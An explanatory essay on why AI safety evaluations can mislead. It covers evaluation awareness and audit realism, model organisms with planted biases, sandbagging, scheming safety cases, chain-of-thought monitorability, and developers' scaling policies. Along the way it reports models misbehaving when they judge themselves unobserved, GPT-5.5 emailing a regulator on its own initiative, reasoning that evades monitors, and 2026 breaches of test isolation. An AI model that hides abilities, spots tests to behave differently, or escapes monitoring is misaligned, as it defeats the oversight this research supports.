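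The scoring method is also part of a test environment. Many software benchmarks count a solution as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests, which assumes that passing code is usable. METR checked this assumption by scoring the same code with two different methods.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38 percent of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Reviewers found none of its code ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical passing solution, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task.

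METR's larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used 296 solutions that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed the solutions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written solutions that their projects had adopted. If they had accepted 34 percent of the AI solutions, for example, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 34/68, or 50 percent.

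Human developers usually revise their code after a review, but the agents could not, so their final acceptance rate might be higher than these results show. How much the gap matters also depends on the threat. A company that wants to replace its programmers needs code that colleagues can maintain, while a criminal only needs an attack that works once, which an automatic test can check well.

### Tests that a model can recognize

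A model that recognizes a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of tests. It misbehaves at rate b₁ in tests it recognizes and at rate b₀ in tests it takes for real use. The tester then measures

r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₀.

If a model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misbehavior in real use is close to b₀, its rate in tests it doesn't recognize. Suppose the model recognizes 90 percent of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 5 percent of the others. An evaluator will measure a rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate, and more runs will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test only partly corrects the error, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

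Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make tests harder for models to recognize. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario for the model being tested, the target. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. Developers use such audits to look for misbehaviour before releasing a model.

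They measured realism by counting how often the target voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which probably understates its awareness. They also showed a copy of the target one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked which looked more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picked the audit, so 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. This measure probably overstates awareness, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not look for one otherwise.

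The first technique, *critique refinement*, uses more inference compute on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the target criticizes each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks whichever of the two looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in a knockout, and the audit continues with the winner. The second technique, DISH, applies to programming. It runs the target inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so the target sees real instructions and tool descriptions.

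The table shows the realism win rates. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested critique refinement on up to 149 scenarios and DISH on 12 programming scenarios with a reworded copy of each.

| Target | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary programming audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
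| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, though the DISH gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. None of the results came near 50 percent. In critique refinement, a copy of the target chose the auditor's actions, so some of the gain may reflect what that model judges realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues had not checked these judgements against human ones.

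The two techniques also interacted. In programming audits of GPT-5.5, DISH alone raised the win rate to 3 percent and no other single technique raised it above 1 percent, but DISH with critique refinement raised it to 9 percent. By the formula above, the interaction was at least 5 percentage points. In another experiment, each audit began with the first message of a real programming session, and the judge compared the audit with the original session. Combining the two techniques brought no further gain in this experiment, and the best single technique left the win rates of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20 percent. Since the task was the same in both transcripts, the models must have been detecting differences in the rest of the session.

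More realistic audits found more misbehaviour in three of the four targets and less in GPT-5.5. Part of this change may have nothing to do with the targets' awareness of being tested, because critique refinement also changed what the audits asked for. The scenarios became longer, more gradual and less blatant. Sonnet 4.6 had refused requests with an explicitly harmful purpose, but went along with harm hidden in routine work. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The realistic audits rarely put it in that position.

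A tester could instead use the extra compute for longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed 235 turns instead of 30, which took roughly as much compute as critique refinement. The worst branches of these longer audits contained more misbehaviour but looked less realistic. The researchers recommend longer audits for finding as many faults as possible in current models, which rarely seem to adapt their behaviour to tests. They consider realism more important for a safety case that relies on the absence of misbehaviour.

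Real conversations give a test realistic details that an auditor would otherwise have to invent. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* has a new model continue past conversations. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, this brought evaluation awareness close to the rate in ordinary traffic. The method works best for behaviour that already occurs in such conversations. Few past users will have given a model the opportunity to steal its own weights, so testers who want to study that still have to invent a scenario.

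### Whether the gap can close

Some part of any test of a catastrophic act has to be fake, because the act must not have its real consequences. Testers may still be able to hide the fake part until the model has acted. For example, a simulated bank can accept a transfer without moving any money, so that evidence that the transfer was fake comes too late to affect the model's decision. Faster computers should help make such simulations more convincing.

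The opportunity itself may still reveal the test. If a chance to steal the model's weights arises once in a million real sessions, a billion sessions will contain 1,000 such chances. If testers create 10,000 more, a model that has these figures and encounters such a chance should assign a 91 percent probability to being in a test, even if every simulation is perfect. Running more tests to get a tighter statistical bound would raise this probability. Testers could lower it by running fewer tests, or by using acts so ordinary that real users request them constantly, but then they would learn less about rare catastrophic acts. This part of the gap will remain as long as real opportunities for catastrophe are rare.

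In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai proposes that developers test the program that trains and aligns models, rather than a single model. They would build many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and inhabitants, run the program in each one, and let the consequences play out to see whether the resulting model causes a disaster there. A model trained entirely inside such a world would know of no other world to compare it with.

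If the simulated worlds are independent draws from some distribution, then by the 3/n rule, 300 worlds without a disaster would let developers be 95 percent confident that the program fails in fewer than about 1 percent of worlds from that distribution. This would take 300 complete training runs and 300 synthetic civilizations' worth of text. Unlimited compute would make the training possible, but the bound applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from the same distribution. Kalai acknowledges this, and argues that a broad range of imperfect worlds is still safer than a single simulation that might be wrong.

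### Weak models in place of human supervisors

The same substitution problem arises when researchers study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can yet run that experiment with vastly superhuman systems, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), working at OpenAI, used a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the future system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels and compared it with a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. They summarized the result as

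performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 75 percent when trained on weak labels and 90 percent when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap (15 of 30 points). The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the weak model scores 88 percent and the strong model scores 90 percent with correct labels, one percentage point of noise in the strong model's score with weak labels changes the recovered share by 50 percentage points.

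When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, ordinary training recovered roughly a quarter of the gap. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent. Models usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the future case. First, a strong model may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because its training text is full of human errors. Second, GPT-4 had already read many human solutions to tasks like those in the experiment, so the weak labels may only have brought out knowledge that people had supplied. No such text will exist for abilities that no human has. Both differences probably make the experiment look more encouraging than the future case.

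*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, a strong model's error is at most its weak supervisor's error minus the amount by which the two disagree. If the strong model copies every mistake its supervisor makes, the two never disagree, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) removed supervisors' mistakes from the experiment by training models only on correct answers to easy questions, which people can usually get right. These models often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions. But people had written about the hard questions too, so the models may still have learned about them in pretraining.

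A weak model may also be a poor substitute for a person. In the debate experiments by Carro's group, people's accuracy rose while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall. A team that had tested only that model might have concluded that debate does not help.

### Models trained to have a fault

To test whether a tool can detect hidden bias or deception, researchers need a model they know has the fault. They often create one by training an ordinary model to misbehave, and call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. The main advantage is control. The researchers know what they planted, so they can check whether the tool finds it, and they can vary the cause, which they cannot do with a fault that arose by accident.

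The main criticism of model organisms is that the result may depend on how researchers planted the fault. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers usually check only whether an organism shows the intended behaviour. They say it should also remain about as capable as the original model, and its reasoning and internal activity should look natural. In a collection of organisms with harmless quirks, two showed the quirk equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept repeating itself.

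Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 model organisms from another collection. The original researchers had trained each one on example answers to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a scale where 100 percent means indistinguishable from the base model, these organisms scored 85.7 percent for chat quality and 46.7 percent for natural-looking reasoning. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by training on pairs of better and worse answers instead, and both scores rose significantly.

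The training method also affected what detection tools found. One tool, the *logit lens*, shows which words a model's intermediate activity makes most likely. It recovered the hidden rules better in organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most with retraining. Among 19 organisms in the collection with harmless quirks, its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. A team that trained a damaged organism could therefore underestimate the tool.

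This pattern did not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues made 163 more organisms with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Among the organisms with racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those with more accurate medical knowledge. Among the organisms with gender bias, the tool revealed less in those with better chat quality. All these findings are correlations, so they do not show that damage to the organism caused the difference in detection.

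Making a model organism more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in another. Other researchers had recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training to avoid leaving obvious traces in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues found that this made the organism's written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons they ran. For example, 11.1 percent of its reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the base model.

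A better remedy was to average the organism with the model it came from:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism weights.

At q = 1 the formula gives the organism, and at q = 0 it gives the original model. For one organism with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while making the model more like the original in other respects. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' threshold. The number q resembles the v/c that connects Bohr's atom with Sommerfeld's, but increasing v/c leads towards a more realistic atom, whereas lowering q leads towards a model without the fault. No value of q gives a model that acquired the fault naturally.

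de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, asked whether findings survive a move from one artificial setting to another. They took three lessons about training on example answers and tested each in a setting other than the one it came from. All three held.

The first lesson, from alignment training, was that a behaviour spreads more widely if the training examples state the reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on a small model trained to box its answers to mathematics questions. With examples alone, the model boxed 10.3 percent of its answers to other questions. When each example also stated that the model always boxes its answers, the rate rose to 94.5 percent. But an irrelevant sentence in the same place raised the rate to 62.5 percent, which they cannot explain, so much of the effect may come from something other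 than the reason.

The other two lessons came from work on model organisms, and de la Fuente and Conmy tested them on a larger model that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy. The first was that training on another model's writing can damage a model's abilities. This had happened to the larger model, and mixing its own answers to ordinary questions into the training data prevented most of the damage. The second was that later, harmless training can erase a planted behaviour. At the worst point, such training removed 88 percent of the effect in one version and 39 percent in another that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy ran this experiment only once per version.

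Three successes out of three are encouraging but weak evidence about such lessons in general. Even if the three were a random sample, the result would be consistent, at the 95 percent level, with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. De la Fuente and Conmy chose the lessons themselves, and they concede that perhaps none of the results is particularly surprising. Their lessons are also about how to train models, while Wang and colleagues studied how well tools detect what training has put into a model, so the lessons can hold in a new setting even if the detection results do not.

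Neither paper compared its model organisms with models that had developed the same fault by accident. Developers could make that comparison for faults already found in released models, such as a tendency to flatter users, by running the same detection tools on both kinds of model. They can't make it for a fault that has never appeared, and researchers proposed model organisms partly to prepare for such faults. Until such a fault appears, a team can at least plant it with several training methods and report how much the tool's success varies between them.

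## Assumptions that more capable models make false

Testers once had good reason to assume that extra tokens would hardly help a model and that a model could not recognize a test. Neither of these lapsing assumptions is safe for today's best models. Testers can't permanently remove a lapsing assumption by spending more, but they can state it, give their reasons for believing it, and watch for signs that it has failed.

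### Ten assumptions to declare

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, and that outside experts should review the justifications. The paper distinguishes testing an existing model from forecasting what later models will do. To forecast, evaluators look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.

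They also distinguish misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, from harm that a model causes by acting on its own. The table lists their conclusions.

| Models | Assumption | Misuse by people | Autonomous action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps justifiable, but difficult if the attacker is a state | Much harder, since a model may notice threats that people miss |
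| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task | Potentially justifiable, with expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify |
| Existing | Evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators have better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify |
| Future | Evaluators have considered every threat from the next models | Perhaps justifiable later, but not yet | Not feasible to justify |
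| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous capabilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously justifiable at present | Same |
| Future | Evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | The compute gap between precursor and danger is large enough | Not robustly justifiable | Same |
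| Future | Evaluators track everything that increases capabilities | Perhaps feasible, if developers must report honestly | Same |
| Future | Forecasts of capabilities are accurate | No track record yet | Same |

The assumption about tracking, which is largely a matter of keeping good records, is the only forecasting assumption that looks achievable soon. It is also the only assumption in the last column that Barnett and Thiergart think might be feasible to justify.

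A more capable model can make the proxy assumption false and a sound test misleading. A tester may assume that a model that cannot reach a planted file on a simulated network could not break into a hospital. This holds only if every route into the hospital requires the skills that the simulation tests. A more persuasive model might instead talk an employee into giving it access. The assumption was reasonable for models that could not deceive anyone, but testers could not tell from the simulation that it no longer held.

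### Whose best effort counts

Evaluators can justify their elicitation more easily for misuse than for autonomous action, because they only have to draw out as much ability as any human attacker could, even if the model might be capable of more. For autonomous action, they have to come close to the limit of what the model can do, and nobody has a way to measure that limit.

A model's capabilities can be far greater than its first test result shows. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

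Developers can let evaluators test versions of a model without safety training and train the model further on dangerous tasks, while the public has only monitored access. Evaluators lose this advantage over attackers if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. The elicitation assumption therefore depends on an assumption about the developer's security. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can match a state, because nobody outside a state's secret services knows what it can do.

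A developer can check the comparison directly for ordinary attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic marked the goal as completed in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. This comparison concerns breaking safeguards rather than drawing out a model's abilities, but it uses the same kind of human standard.

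No such comparison is available for autonomous action. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Evaluators can try to prevent this by training the model on examples of success. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work for abilities that people can demonstrate, but nobody can supply examples of a skill that no human has. Evaluators could safely assume that a model was trying its best when models were too weak to plan otherwise, but this assumption lapses as models become more capable.

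### The gap between warning and danger

Forecasting relies on a period in which a model shows the precursor but is not yet dangerous. Suppose the precursor appears at training compute P and the danger at gP, and evaluators test whenever compute has grown by a factor of r. The first test after the precursor appears may come as late as rP, so they can be sure of a warning only if g is at least r. If g is smaller, and the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a warning is

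ln g / ln r.

For example, suppose evaluators test at 1, 4 and 16 units of compute, and the precursor appears at 5 units.

| Gap g | Danger appears at | What the test at 16 finds | Chance of a warning for a precursor at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | The danger | 50% |
| 3 | 15 | The danger | 79% |
| 6 | 30 | Only the precursor | 100% |

Poor elicitation reduces the usable gap. If evaluators can't detect the precursor until compute has doubled again, they need a gap of at least 2 × 4 = 8, so a sixfold gap may give no warning.

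If developers test more often, a smaller gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is enough, so the assumption that a particular testing interval is short enough is temporary. But no testing schedule helps if the two appear together, which Barnett and Thiergart point out may happen if they have a common cause, such as a better training method. Nobody can currently predict how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

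### From fixed intervals to judgement

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) was a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. As quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as additional compute. It also required tests every three months, because better tools and further training can improve a model with little new compute.

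The policy combined this schedule with a sixfold safety buffer. If a warning came as late as the schedule allowed, effective compute could then grow by another factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the danger appeared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates one year's progress with a ninefold increase. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in about 67 days. If AI systems helped double the pace, to 81-fold a year, the same growth would take about 34 days. More capable models can therefore shorten the warning period even when the gap in compute stays the same.

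After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and found that the latest tests had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic said its methods could not confidently predict buffers. The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure. It also lengthened the calendar interval to six months because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized the new version for promising only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

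According to the review, some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who commented on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* said that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but that the models were so far below the danger thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across.

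That was a reasonable argument in 2024, but it weakens as models approach the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out that level of capability with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The 2026 policy no longer sets a fixed compute interval. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under the illustrative figures above, effective compute would triple in six months at the normal pace and grow ninefold at the doubled pace, so the extra analyses would matter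 most when progress was fastest.

Those analyses depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as significant. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy is so flexible and so easy for the company to change that it amounts to asking for trust. The old rule was easier for outsiders to check, but it only guaranteed how often Anthropic would test, and the company had no good evidence that the gap was as large as the rule assumed.

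### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Another model can read this *chain of thought* and flag signs that the first one intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, calls this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity.

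They give two reasons to expect useful information in the text. The first is the transformer's design. Information passes through the layers in one direction as the model processes a token, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 40 sequential steps and a model can do only 10 steps between written notes, so it has to write at least three notes. A model that could do all 40 steps internally would not need to write any, and a monitor might find nothing suspicious. Korbak and colleagues expect that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to reason more internally.

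The second reason is that models often write out reasoning they could have done silently. This habit is weaker protection, because a model that knows someone is reading might stop. Even reasoning that a model has to write out could be unreadable if the model gave words private meanings, though models trained on human text have mostly used words as people do.

Developers' choices can also make a model's reasoning less readable. If developers reward only correct final answers on a much larger scale, the reasoning text may drift away from ordinary language. If they reward reasoning that looks good, the text may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. They may also adopt designs in which models reason in internal numbers instead of words. Developers can therefore partly preserve readable reasoning by giving up some performance or convenience.

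Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that a language model can score with little compute. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

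In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could not assume that a monitor that worked on an earlier model's reasoning would work as well on Astra's. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a safety case based on such monitors would also need evidence that the model could not cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. The paper links to prediction markets on its assumptions, through which readers can report that one is failing.

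Evaluators have also assumed that an isolated test environment keeps a model's actions from affecting the outside world. Incidents in 2026 showed that this was false for some of the most capable models.

### Watching a declared assumption

Military planners have a method for working with assumptions that may fail. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research institution, developed it for the United States Army, and *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 1993) describes it. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to failed assumptions that an organization's leaders had forgotten they were making.

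Planners first list a plan's assumptions. They then look for those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan depends on them, and *vulnerable*, meaning that plausible events could make them false. For each of these, they choose *signposts*, observations that would show the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. They also take *shaping actions* to keep the assumption true and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, says the aim is to confront uncertainty honestly rather than to estimate the plan's chance of success.

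Suppose a developer plans to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete half of an attack on a simulated hospital network, and tests for this after every fourfold increase in compute. The plan assumes that a model needs at least four times as much compute to become dangerous as to complete half the attack. If the gap is smaller, a model could become dangerous between two tests. A new training method could narrow the gap enough to make the assumption false.

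The developer can't measure the hospital gap in advance, but it can measure the gap on easier networks that earlier models have beaten. If successive networks gave gaps of 12, 9 and 7, the trend would be a signpost that the next gap might be too small. As a shaping action, the developer could test after every doubling, so that a twofold gap would be enough. As a hedge, it could build the stronger safeguards now.

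A developer could commit to acting on the signpost by including it in a safety case that is updated during deployment. The safety case would state that the gap is at least sixfold, give the three measurements as evidence, and name a result that would overturn the claim. If the gap measured for the next network were fivefold, the developer would have to withdraw the claim and either test more often or find another argument for safety.

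Signposts work best when an assumption fails gradually. If a single improvement produces the precursor and the danger at the same time, the signpost gives no advance warning, and only the hedge helps. A model could also keep the measured gap looking normal by hiding its abilities.

Some safety cases need revision because a whole line of argument expires. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider a model that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, which they call scheming. They divide the risk into three factors:

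P(disaster from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(disaster, if it schemes).

Suppose these are 1 percent, 10 percent and 10 percent, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. If a later model can certainly scheme and the other factors stay the same, the risk rises to 1 in 100. A developer that had relied on the model's inability to scheme would then need much stronger evidence about the other two factors. Balesni and colleagues warn that numerical estimates of such probabilities would currently be unreliable, and that researchers have not confidently established many of the assumptions these arguments need.

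Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applies part of this approach. Its argument about misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is close to the first assumption in Barnett and Thiergart's table. Its listed limitations include that capabilities may change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

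### What the law asks for

European and Californian rules require developers to disclose some of this information, but neither requires a full list of the assumptions behind an evaluation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying their decision to accept those risks. The report must explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, much like RAND's signposts, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs.

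California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what would lead them to revise the framework. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A developer could comply without stating the assumptions under which its tests support its conclusions. According to its policy, Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific thresholds in separate documents.

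### Incomplete lists and the case for halting

We can never know that a list of assumptions is complete. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *Safety by Measurement* that tests can confirm that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and that abilities that seem manageable on their own may be dangerous in combination. As the number of abilities grows, there are soon too many combinations to test.

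Barnett and Thiergart accept that their list of assumptions is not exhaustive, but argue that declaring assumptions opens a developer's reasoning to scrutiny and may prevent a false sense of security. Outside reviewers can then notice what is missing, which they can't do if the developer publishes only a score. This is a good reason to require lists, but a list may be incomplete even if reviewers find no gaps.

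Even a complete list of plausible assumptions may give little assurance. If a safety case depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 95 percent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole argument, a developer would need to be about 99.5 percent confident in each assumption.

Some of the assumptions in the table may be impossible to justify with tests that only observe behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart agree but still recommend running the tests, because a model that succeeds at a task has at least the ability the task requires. They object only to treating a model's failure as evidence of safety when nobody has justified the assumptions.

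Their most controversial proposal is that regulators could halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. By their own judgments of the assumptions, a regulator who applied this strictly would stop most frontier development now. They do not consider this a flaw, because they put the burden of proof on the developer.

Anthropic argues in its policy against halting alone, because if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. The company commits to delaying a highly capable model for safety reasons if it has a clear lead, or if competitors have shown that they can contain the risk. The argument against halting alone has less force against Barnett and Thiergart's proposed rule, which would cover every developer under a regulator's authority, though developers in other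 countries might still continue.

Developers can also stop one activity while continuing others. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause limits misuse by the public. It gives less protection against autonomous action by the models, because the company could still train a powerful misaligned model and use it internally, which Barnett and Thiergart warn could itself lead to a catastrophe.
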